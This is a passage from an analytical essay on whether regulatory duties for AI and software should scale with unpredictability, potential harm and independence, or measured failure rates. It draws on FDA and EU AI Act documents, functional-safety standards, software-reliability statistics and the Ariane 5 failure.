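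Controllability is thus an early measure of independence from human correction. The ratings leave out how likely the steering system is to fall short, and whether it would fail the same way each time. A car maker can't get a lower level by promising that the software is reliable, because the level is meant to determine how much work must go into making it reliable.

### The FDA's grid for generative AI devices

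Regulators have started to apply similar reasoning to systems whose outputs vary. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, covers medical devices built on models that generate text or other content. It outlines what the FDA's press office called "a possible two-axis framework for risk assessment". The first axis is what a function does and how independently it does it, and the second is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

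*FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes four positions on the activity axis. Functions at the lowest position give information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke. Functions at the second give information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. Functions at the third act under a clinician's supervision, and those at the fourth act entirely alone.

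*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, reports where the FDA placed its examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, as does advice on adjusting basal insulin, the slow-acting background dose many people with diabetes inject, even though the software only supplies information in both cases. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks below ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. An antibiotic prescribed by mistake usually causes only minor problems, while a clot-dissolving drug can cause fatal bleeding in the wrong patient. The law firm Wilson Sonsini observes that a function that takes action does not automatically fall into the highest-risk group.

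Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. As a function becomes more autonomous, oversight falls and a wrong output is more likely to do harm. In the notation above, the activity axis represents *u* and the consequence axis represents *h*. Because the grid has no axis for *q*, it can show how important it is to assess a particular product's risk, but not how high that risk is.

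Much of the detail in the paper concerns who could catch a mistake. The FDA is considering whether software for patients carries more risk than the same software for clinicians, since patients may be less able to judge an output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes a similar question about generalist doctors and specialists. According to Crowell & Moring, the agency may also place measurements and laboratory-type tests higher on the consequence axis, even when they don't recommend any action, because users often cannot verify them. That seems to be the wrong axis, since being unable to check a false glucose reading makes a patient more likely to act on it but doesn't make the resulting harm more severe. The higher placement still makes sense because a greater likelihood of harm also raises the risk.

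Developers could not easily lower a function's position by rewording its output. An output can become more directive by being more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A function's position can also change during a conversation. A patient may start by asking what basal insulin is and, twenty messages later, be told how many units to inject tonight. The FDA is therefore considering whether to assess chatbots over whole, realistic conversations. For tools used to decide when a patient needs urgent care, it would count unnecessary referrals as well as missed emergencies, because sending everyone to hospital also does harm.

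In the paper, the FDA names variable output, along with open-ended inputs and change after release, as a reason why established test methods may not work. In a passage quoted by Digital Health Insights, the agency doubts that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" suit these devices. It is considering replacing those methods with an assessment modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by a trial under real or realistic clinical conditions. The amount of testing at each stage would depend on the device's risk.

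Innolitics lists ten elements of the benchmark stage. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the device's permitted scope, and showing appropriate uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill: medical knowledge, gathering and analysing information, calculation, and communication. Two concern whether that skill stays consistent, one across repeated runs, rephrased questions, reordered inputs and long conversations, and the other across groups of patients. The tenth applies only to agents and includes planning within safe limits, noticing when a tool has returned an error, and stopping for human approval before an irreversible step.

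Reproducibility across repeated runs is therefore part of one of the ten elements. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, makes up most of another. People use "predictable" to mean either of these, among other things, and the FDA would test for both after establishing how much was at stake. A device that gave the same wrong insulin advice on every run would pass the reproducibility test but fail the one on medical knowledge.

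Variability does play some part in which devices get scrutiny, because the FDA's paper covers only generative devices. A fixed insulin calculator is outside its scope, whatever harm it could do. Crowell & Moring thinks the FDA is signalling that AI may need more careful regulation than other embedded software. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Covington sees no sign of a separate standard of evidence for generative devices, only familiar requirements that are harder to meet. Covington's reading fits better with the FDA's statement, quoted by Innolitics, that it "does not regulate GenAI as such", but regulates medical devices. On either reading, the paper distinguishes among generative devices by activity and consequence.

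The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drift. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, though it sells regulatory services and had proposed the idea to the agency in 2024. Lenz is more doubtful, having found the FDA reluctant to make such trades even where its guidance permits them. If the FDA adopted the trade, open-ended and changing devices would carry different duties from fixed ones at the same level of risk. Predictability would then have a narrower role than setting the tier.

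The grid shows how the FDA is thinking about tiers, but it currently places no duty on anyone. The FDA describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance and says it proposes no change of policy. The paper leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. Covington points out that the grid has no stated connection to the three existing classes of medical device, which run from Class I for low risk to Class III for high, and that the FDA has not said how much testing each region would require. Formal guidance could be years away. The agency published its paper on adaptive software in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance only later, although it approved the first change control plans as early as 2020.

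### The draft European guidelines on high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act already has legal tiers. Its high-risk tier includes AI systems that are safety components of regulated products needing outside assessment. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, a system is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, or if its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger people or property.

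The European Commission interprets failure broadly. It includes incorrect outputs, such as false alarms and missed detections, as well as loss of availability, unstable or drifting performance, late responses, and misclassifications that lead to hazardous control decisions. Variability is therefore only one of several kinds of failure, and a vision system that has consistently misread the same kind of glove since its release can fail in this sense, as can one that drifts. The risk must be more than theoretical, and it must involve physical or mental harm or damage to property. Inconvenience and purely financial loss don't count.

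The Commission's best example is an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy rather than to perform a safety function, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. A system that learns a family's habits and turns the heating down when they go out is not a safety component if the worst result of a mistake is a cold living room. Yet this second system may well be less predictable, since it keeps adjusting to the household.

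The Commission treats software that times the closing of lift doors as a possible safety component, even if the provider only wanted to shorten waits. It treats software that directs agricultural spraying the same way, because the software may fail to allow for people nearby. A system that recommends music in a connected toy is not a safety component. As with the FDA's view of disclaimers, a provider's description of a product does not settle how it is classified.

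The amendments of July 2026 changed the legal text after the Commission had published its draft. According to Recital 7 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the old definition risked extending the high-risk tier beyond what risk justified. Under the amended Article 6, systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or performance are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The gas optimiser therefore still qualifies. An optimiser whose failure could only flood an empty warehouse seems no longer to qualify, because the exception doesn't mention property, although the general definition still does. The final guidelines could clarify this.

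Those guidelines are due by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, which also reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July. The published version is still the May draft. The high-risk rules that depend on it start to apply to AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. A separate list of high-risk uses, in Annex III of the Act, classifies systems by their purpose and takes effect on 2 December 2027.

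On the product route, a system's tier depends both on possible harm and on whether the product needs third-party assessment, a requirement that self-evolving behaviour can trigger under the Machinery Regulation. The Act therefore uses possible harm to identify candidates for the tier, then relies on product laws that sometimes use other criteria.

### Crossing use with technology

Possible harm determines how much evidence a regulator should want, but not whether anyone can produce it. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) treats these questions separately by combining three technology classes with six usage levels, which describe how the AI relates to a safety function. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 has borrowed the three classes. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

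| Usage level | How the AI relates to the safety function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network that decides when to stop a robot |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions automatically | A network that warns technicians of a worn sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, with automated decisions possible in the function it helps to develop | A tool that generates part of a shutdown program |
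| B2 | Used only in development, with no such decisions possible | A tool that suggests tests to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety system, but able to affect it indirectly | An optimiser that runs a reactor close to its pressure limit |
| D | Outside the safety system and kept from affecting it | A network that plans the canteen menu |

At levels A1 to C, engineers can apply existing functional-safety standards to class I technology. Class II technology needs further requirements chosen for the case, and the report gives no adequate set of methods for class III. At level D, AI of any class needs no functional-safety requirements of its own as long as the separation holds.

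The technology class reflects something close to predictability, although a system's class can change as research advances, even if the system does not. The usage level shows whether an AI mistake can affect the safety function, while the SIL shows how much depends on that function. A network at level A1 might guard a machine that can bruise a finger or one that can crush a skull, so the usage levels are not quite a scale of harm. A full description of the second machine would need all three labels, for example A1, class II and SIL 2.

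This arrangement also shows a limit of imposing heavier duties on unpredictable systems. If a developer wants to put class III technology in charge of a safety function, more documents and audits will not help, because nobody knows which ones would be enough. The engineers can, however, change how the network is used, for example by installing an ordinary laser scanner that stops the robot whenever anything enters its cell, and letting the network only plan the robot's movements. The network then moves from level A1 to level C, or to D if the separation is good enough. A regulator who considered only the network's unpredictability would give the manufacturer no credit for adding the scanner.

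A technical report can only provide information. The report's planned successor, the unfinished ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. It has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples of application. The lack of a finished specification matters most for class II, where the report calls for additional methods and the specification is meant to define what those methods must achieve.

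### Ranking four systems both ways

The practical difference between the two views appears when one applies them to the same systems. Consider four:

- An insulin-dose calculator that runs a fixed formula. The user types in a glucose reading and a meal, reads off a dose and injects it.
- A vision model with frozen parameters that stops a robot when it detects a person. Nobody reviews its decisions, which take effect in a fraction of a second.
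- A chatbot that drafts advertisements for garden furniture. It writes something different each time, and an employee reads the drafts before publishing any.
- An agent built on a language model that changes patients' medication without supervision. It reads their records, chooses a drug or dose and sends the order to the pharmacy.

The table ranks them from the heaviest duties (1) to the lightest (4).

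| System | Rank if duties rise with unpredictability | Rank if duties rise with harm and independence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that changes medication | 1 | 1 |
| Chatbot that drafts advertisements | 2 | 4 |
| Frozen vision model that stops a robot | 3 | 2 |
| Fixed insulin-dose calculator | 4 | 3 |

The agent is hard to predict, its orders can kill, and nobody checks them. It would therefore go in the strictest tier whether tiers were based on predictability or on possible harm and independence. Cases like this don't show which basis is better, although people who favor predictability tiers often seem to have such systems in mind.

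The chatbot drops from second place to last. Its drafts vary more than the output of the vision model or the calculator, but they can't injure anyone, and a bad one wastes a minute of an employee's time. The vision model and the calculator, which can injure people, each move up a place. This is the right correction if the tiers are meant to prevent injuries.

The order of the vision model and the calculator is less certain, because an insulin overdose and a robot arm can both kill. The vision model ranks higher here because the arm acts on its output without a person checking it, while a user may notice that the calculator has proposed three times the usual dose. A new patient might not notice, and an assessor who gave that more weight could reasonably reverse the order.

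Suppose the manufacturer connects the insulin calculator to a pump that delivers each dose automatically. The calculator uses the same formula and gives the same output for every input, so its predictability ranking doesn't change. But it now acts more independently, because the user no longer sees the dose before the pump delivers it. On the FDA's activity axis, the calculator would move from directing action to taking action, and it would now rank at least as high as the vision model.

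### Models with no fixed use

All four of those systems have a known job. A general-purpose language model does not, which is the most serious difficulty for harm-based tiers. The same model could draft the advertisements and run the medication agent, and its developer may not know how each customer uses it. If the regulator assumes the worst plausible use, every capable model goes into the top tier, and the tiers no longer distinguish one capable model from another. Relying on the developer's stated purpose would let a developer get a lower tier by stating a harmless one.

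The usual reply is to assign the tier to the finished function. In the FDA's paper, evaluation applies to the device as the manufacturer has configured it for real users, and Wilson Sonsini notes that benchmark results for the underlying model alone are unlikely to be enough. Instructions, retrieved documents, safeguards and the user interface all affect how a device performs and what harm it could do. The medication agent is dangerous partly because someone gave it access to the pharmacy's ordering system, while the advertising chatbot has no such access. Similarly, engineers assign a SIL to the function of shutting a valve rather than to the controller's microprocessor.

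This works well for products with a defined function, but it leaves two gaps. One is the general chatbot, which isn't sold as a medical device but which people still ask about insulin. Covington complains that the FDA's grid doesn't help decide whether such a function is a device at all. If the function isn't a device, its position on the grid has no effect, however much harm a wrong answer could do.

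The other gap concerns the model's developer. A company that builds a medical device on someone else's model may know little about how that model was trained or when it will change. The FDA has suggested a voluntary scheme in which model developers would file confidential information with the agency for device makers to refer to. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would remain responsible for the finished product. Few developers may take part, since they have little to gain from disclosure.

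The AI Act handles the second gap by using a different criterion for models. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", in the words of the European Parliament's note. Capability is a rough guide to the worst harm a model could do across all its uses. A model that cannot write working software, for example, will not help anyone much with a cyberattack. The guide is only rough because the same capability does little damage in one setting and a great deal in another.

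Basing the tier on predictability would not avoid the difficulty. Without knowing who uses a general-purpose model, a regulator could establish that its answers vary. But that finding would be the same for the advertising chatbot and the medication agent, so it would not help the regulator decide which of them needs attention.

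## The case for setting tiers by measured failure rates

Harm-based tiers depend on what a wrong output could do and on whether anyone would catch it. They leave out *q*, the chance that the output is wrong. On the third view, a regulator should measure how often a system fails dangerously in use and base the system's duties on that rate. Two programs that each give a dangerous dose to one patient in 2,000 belong in the same tier, even if one errs at random and the other errs on the same patients every time.

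The word "dangerously" reintroduces some judgement about harm. Without it, a chatbot that often suggests bad names for pets would face heavier obligations than an emergency valve that sticks once in every 500 times it is needed. Engineers who work on failure rates for AI usually go further and set a target based on the hazard before they measure anything, as with safety integrity levels (SILs). Their work is still relevant to tiering by measured rates, because a regulator can use those rates only if someone can measure them.

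### How a fixed program can have a failure probability

It may seem odd to give a deterministic program a failure probability, since it is either always right or always wrong on a given input. The randomness comes from the inputs. Call the set of inputs on which the program gives a dangerous output its failure region, *F*, and call the probability distribution of the inputs it meets in use its operational profile. The failure probability is then the chance that an input *X*, drawn from the operational profile, lands in the failure region:

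*p* = P(*X* ∈ *F*) = Σ P(*x*), summed over every input *x* in *F*

Suppose the hospital's dosing program has the right constant but drops the first digit of any weight of 100 kilograms or more, so that a patient of 104 kilograms gets the dose for a 4-kilogram baby. The failure region contains 501 of the 1,491 weights that the program accepts, or about a third. In a children's hospital, however, perhaps one patient in 2,000 weighs that much, so *p* is 0.0005. (In a hospital for adults the same program would have a much higher *p*.)

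The formula also works for nondeterministic programs. If *r*(*x*) is the chance of a dangerous output on input *x*, then *p* = Σ P(*x*)*r*(*x*) over all inputs. For a deterministic program, *r*(*x*) is always 0 or 1. A program that gave a wrong dose in one run out of 2,000, whatever the patient's weight, would have *r*(*x*) = 0.0005 for every input, and so the same *p* as the program that drops digits. A tier scheme based on predictability would put these two programs in different tiers, although they give wrong doses equally often.

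Testers can estimate the failure rate by drawing inputs from the operational profile, running the system and counting the dangerous outputs. They don't need to map the failure region, which would be hopeless for a neural network that reads images.

### Spending a safety budget on a model's errors

Braband, of the rail company Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, apply this kind of reasoning to SILs in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They would choose an AI system's SIL according to the hazard, as for any other control system. Engineers normally allocate all of the failure probability that a SIL allows to hardware, because they assume that careful development has reduced software faults to an acceptable level. Braband and Schäbe don't think that assumption suits machine learning, because a learned model is a statistical fit to data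 and will make some errors. They would therefore allocate part of the allowed failure probability to the model.

Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. The measurements of left objects follow a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation σ, and those of right objects follow another bell curve further up the scale. The classifier labels everything above a threshold *z* as "right". If the dangerous mistake is to label a left object "right", its probability is

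α = 1 − Φ((*z* − *m*)/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. This classifier is deterministic, and its failure region consists of the left objects that measure more than *z*.

The developers estimate *m* and σ from a sample of left objects, and an unlucky sample could make the estimates inaccurate. Braband and Schäbe replace each estimate with a pessimistic bound that has a small probability γ of being too optimistic. With two such bounds, the AI's share of the budget has to cover α + 2γ. For SIL 1, with its limit of 0.1, Braband and Schäbe give half to the hardware and half to the AI, and split the AI's 0.05 into α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

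Suppose the developers have measured 100 left objects, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. If they took these figures as exact, a threshold of 13.9 would keep α at 0.025. The pessimistic bounds raise the mean to about 10.5 and the standard deviation to about 2.4, so the threshold has to be about 15.1. With only ten objects and the same measured mean and standard deviation, it would have to be about 19.6. Developers with little data can therefore still meet the safety target, but their classifier will be less useful because a higher threshold makes it label more right objects "left".

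Braband and Schäbe call the example academic, because they assumed the bell curves. They end by challenging other researchers to say what assumptions would support a safety argument that meets a recognised standard, given a set of points in a plane that belong to two classes and no knowledge of how the points arose. If nobody can answer, they think at least some kinds of AI are unusable in safety functions. In the meantime, they suggest putting a simpler conventional system with the necessary SIL behind the AI, to check its dangerous decisions and block them.

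Their proposal also uses the terms of IEC 61508 loosely. It counts the model's errors toward the limit on random failures, although such errors would be classed as systematic under the standard.

### A numerical target for recognising stop signs

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) classifies design faults as "systematic" but still quantifies them. Safety standards set a target for the whole safety function, and a design fault can make the function miss that target just as a burnt-out chip can. Developers should avoid and remove such faults, but some will remain, so the team, from a Fraunhofer software institute in Germany, proposes forecasting how often those will become active. It considers this especially reasonable for machine learning, where faults are likely to remain and good methods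 exist for estimating how often they matter.

Their example is a camera component that has to recognise stop signs in Germany. The dangerous failure is to miss a sign without warning the rest of the car that the answer may be wrong. The target is to show with 99.99% confidence that the probability of this failure is at most 0.002. If the developers test the component on 100,000 images that each contain a stop sign, it must fail in this way on fewer than 149 of them. The limit is below 200, which would be an observed rate of exactly 0.002, to allow for a lucky sample.

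That calculation assumes that the car never leaves the test conditions and that every test image is labeled correctly. Kläs and colleagues drop these assumptions and add safeguards one at a time. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Change to the calculation | Miss rate that testing may allow |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0020 |
| The component meets conditions outside the test, such as French roads or redesigned signs, in 0.05% of uses | 0.0015 |
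| The component warns the car about at least 30% of its misses | 0.0021 |
| A satellite-position check catches about half of the uses outside the test conditions | 0.0025 |
| People have mislabelled 0.1% of the test images | 0.0015 |

Label errors have a surprisingly large effect. In the simplest version of the test, an error rate of one label in a thousand cuts the acceptable number of misses from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64. This is because Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, where every wrong label hides a missed sign.

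The result combines measurement with opinion, because the 0.05% comes partly from records of where cars have driven and partly from experts. Nobody can estimate that figure from statistics alone. The researchers recommend using general-purpose detectors of unfamiliar images but leave them out of the calculation, since developers have no representative sample of unfamiliar images on which to measure how well the detectors work. The researchers also require a separate argument that the developers reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable, so that a good result doesn't excuse an easily avoidable fault.

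Kläs and colleagues planned to try their method on real applications. Two years later, engineers had still not settled the wider question of how to argue that a learned component is safe. The IET, a British engineering institution, wrote in its guidance *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system operates deterministically and safely. AI leaves a gap that other arguments have to fill, and the IET found no generally agreed norms for them. Ladkin (2024) wrote in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that statistical techniques could in theory evaluate black-box machine learning but were "controversial at time of writing".

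### The dispute over failure rates for software

Khlaaf objects to borrowing methods from hardware safety, such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and what would follow. This method suits parts with measured failure rates. Khlaaf argues that treating software failures as random is technically infeasible and doesn't help engineers find the design problems that cause them. A focus on parts also misses failures that arise only when sound parts interact, and a system can do harm while meeting its specification. Khlaaf also warns that developers who misuse safety engineering terms can give people a false sense of safety.

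Khlaaf's objection seems to apply mainly to failure rates for components, since the paper itself gives a likelihood for a hazard of the whole system. One of its illustrations puts the likelihood that a language model's biased text will harm some groups between one in 1,000 and one in ten. The objection has less force against tests of a complete product in realistic use, because those tests also count failures that come from interactions. Knowing how often a system fails may be enough for a regulator to set a tier, but a developer who has to repair the system also needs to know why it fails.

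A sharper dispute began in 2022 in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British network of safety engineers. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) pointed out that standards give conflicting advice. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, while the aviation standard DO-178C warns engineers not to use software failure rates as they use hardware failure rates. Daniels and Tudor agree with DO-178C. Many statistical models treat each run of a program like a coin toss, with the same chance of failure every time. Daniels and Tudor consider this assumption unwarranted for most software, because programs have memory and their surroundings change.

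In one of their examples, a program adds 1 to a counter on each run, and the counter cannot go above 65,535. The program works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. In another, a program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure, making its owners very confident in it, and then fail on 29 February 2020.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that these are examples of bad statistics. A tester first has to define a trial, including the program's starting state. Ladkin describes a device that shuts down a nuclear reactor and clears its memory before each use. Earlier runs cannot affect later ones, so the comparison with coin tosses is fair. In the leap-year example, the date is one of the program's inputs, and the test covered only past dates, so it supports no conclusion about future ones.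 Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *Letter to the Editor*, called this failure to sample all the relevant dates a textbook mistake.

The replies are right about the mathematics, but Daniels and Tudor also point out that, in practice, testers may not know what all the inputs are. Ladkin gives the example of experimenters who jammed satellite-navigation signals in the North Sea and took a ship through the area. The ship's radar stopped working. The manufacturer told them that the radar didn't use satellite navigation, but one small component turned out to take its timing from the satellites. Such surprises seem at least as likely with a neural network, which may respond to the colour of a factory floor even though nobody intended it to.

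Daniels and Tudor also argue that flawed requirements are a bigger problem than flawed code. An Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw in 1993, partly because its software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until sensors registered weight on both main landing gear struts. The software met its requirements, so a tester checking it against them would have recorded a success. The misprinted dosing program would likewise pass if the tester calculated the expected doses from the same misprint. A measured failure rate is therefore only as good as the definition of failure behind it. Pan and colleagues would define failure for AI systems to include unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and right answers reached by invalid reasoning. They would count a system as successful when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the case to a person. A regulator would have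 to watch that last rule, because a system that referred every case would record no failures.

Daniels and Tudor recommend formal methods as an alternative to statistics. These methods use mathematical proof to check software against a precise specification, and Tudor's company develops a tool for this. They also cite almost 30 years in which no airliner in passenger service was lost because software developed to the aviation standard failed to meet its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini reply that an appeal to 30 years of experience is itself a vague statistical argument. Proof is also hard to apply to a neural network that has no precise specification.

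Avoiding statistics also has drawbacks. Ladkin describes a company whose industrial sensors have gone decades without a software failure. Their software is older than the current edition of IEC 61508, so the standard nominally requires the company to rewrite it before using the sensors in a new safety-critical application. The company would then give up a program with an excellent record for a new one with almost no record.

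### How much testing a claim needs

The 299 clean runs that support a claimed failure rate below 1% are one case of a general rule. For 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, the chance of *n* clean independent trials, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, has to fall to 5%, which gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The same rule holds for failures per hour, with hours of operation in place of trials. The table applies it to the upper edge of each SIL band, the least demanding failure rate that still qualifies.

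| Safety integrity level | Clean demands needed | Clean hours of continuous operation needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million (34,000 years) |

An annex to IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, uses the lower edge of each band instead and calls for about ten times as much evidence.

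The two columns differ so much because a tester can skip the waiting time between demands. An emergency shutdown system may face one real demand a year, but if a simulator can produce a realistic demand every ten seconds, 30,000 of them take three and a half days. A system that controls something continuously has no waiting time to skip, so its testing can be shortened only if the simulation runs faster than real time and is still realistic.

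The trials also have to be independent. A camera recording 30 frames a second collects 3,000 pictures in under two minutes, but if they all show the same stop sign in the same light, they amount to little more than one trial.

If developers change the software after a failure, testers must start again, because the earlier trials tested a different program. Daniels and Tudor write that testers must start again after any failure, but if the software is unchanged, testers can count the failure and continue. With one failure, supporting a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 4,740 trials instead of 3,000. The stop-sign test allows as many as 148 misses.

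Tiers set by demonstrated failure rates partly reflect how much testing each company could afford. If a start-up runs 300 trials without a failure and a large company runs 30,000, the start-up can claim a failure probability below 1% and the large company one below 0.01%. The regulator will then put the start-up's product in a stricter tier, even though the two products may be equally safe. The stricter tier is defensible because the regulator knows less about the start-up's product.

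Two 1993 papers describe the limits of testing for the most demanding applications. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, concluded that standard statistical methods require impractical amounts of testing for life-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Their concern arose from the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

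Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should believe after watching a program run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a one-in-ten chance of lasting another 9,000. The observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing to give it an even chance of lasting another billion.

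Finding and repairing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

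### Ways to reach stricter targets

The most obvious way to collect 300 million hours is to run many copies at once. A million copies would need only 300 hours each, or 12.5 days. Daniels and Tudor object that a million one-hour runs give no confidence that the software will run for two hours. Ladkin replies that a million copies doing one trial each is statistically the same, or nearly the same, as one copy doing a million trials. Both can be right, depending on what counts as a trial. If a program adds 1 every minute to the counter with a limit of 65,535, it will fail after about 45 days. All million copies would run for 12.5 days without revealing the fault. If the program restarts every night and resets the counter, the fault never appears, and the short runs are a fair test.

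Running many copies works best after release, when customers supply the hours. A regulator could use the resulting data to move a product to another tier, but not to choose its first one. Calculating a failure rate also requires a record of how much customers use the product. Pan and colleagues point out that records of AI failures rarely include this, so they yield counts rather than rates. Twelve reported injuries could mean one injury per hundred uses or one per hundred million. Frequent updates also leave less time to accumulate hours on each version. If a developer replaces the model every three months and each version needs its own 300 million hours, about 137,000 copies have to run around the clock.

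Developers can also use evidence from before the test. In Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with some prior knowledge, prior belief can count as extra hours of failure-free running. If the developers want an even chance of a million failure-free hours and test for only 1,000, their earlier evidence has to be equivalent to the other 999,000. A good record with the same development method provides far less than that. If a method has produced *n* successful products out of *n*, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the probability that the next product will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

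The most promising approach is to add an independent safeguard, so that the AI system can meet a less strict target. Suppose a shutdown function may fail on at most one demand in a million. A neural network alone would need three million trials without a failure. If a hard-wired backup fails independently once in 1,000 demands, the network may also fail once in 1,000, and 3,000 such trials are enough. The British nuclear reactor Sizewell B used this approach with conventional software. Its main software-based protection system was allowed to fail on up to one demand in 1,000 because the plant had other protections, including a hard-wired secondary system. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2022 letter, statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the system met this target.

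The safeguard has to be independent of the system it backs up. Butler and Finelli warned against assuming that separately written programs fail independently, and Littlewood and Strigini explain one reason they may not, which is that some inputs are hard for any program to handle. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard inputs, independently of the other, and on no others. Each program fails once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail together once in a million, but they do so once in 10,000. A backup that works on a different principle, such as a pressure switch behind a neural network, is less likely to fail on the same inputs.

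British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s limited how much a plant's designers could rely on software. However good the software seemed, designers were to assume it would fail at least once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from something other than the software.

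## Systems that are predictably wrong

Those guidelines made designers look beyond software for extra protection, because a backup helps only if it still works when the main system fails. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several units or channels fail together. Deterministic software is especially prone to this, because if one copy of a program is wrong on an input, every copy will be.

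Official inquiries have examined two costly, repeatable errors, one in a rocket with a duplicate guidance unit and the other in an Australian formula that calculated welfare debts. Neither system used machine learning, and both were about as predictable as software can be.

### The identical backup on Ariane 5

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains how a number too large for its 16-bit format led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 in June 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, units that measure its orientation and movement. One fed the flight computer while the other ran on standby, and both had the same hardware and software.

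The number depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and its format could hold values only up to 32,767. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4, on which the number never came near that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The standby unit reached the limit 36.7 seconds into the flight sequence and shut down, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. With no working unit to switch to, the flight computer processed the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket broke up a little over two seconds after the first shutdown.

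The calculation that failed served no purpose in flight. It aligned the units before launch, but kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of a requirement more than ten years old, meant to let launch crews quickly restart an interrupted Ariane 4 countdown. They had done that once, in 1989. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected to save computing time, because they reasoned that these three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data.

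The shutdown was a design choice. The specification required the unit to stop its processor after any error of this type, which makes sense if the cause is a damaged chip and the backup has a working one. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board attributed this choice to a culture that dealt only with random hardware failures. As a result, the software switched off two physically sound computers. The Board recommended that such units keep sending their best estimate instead.

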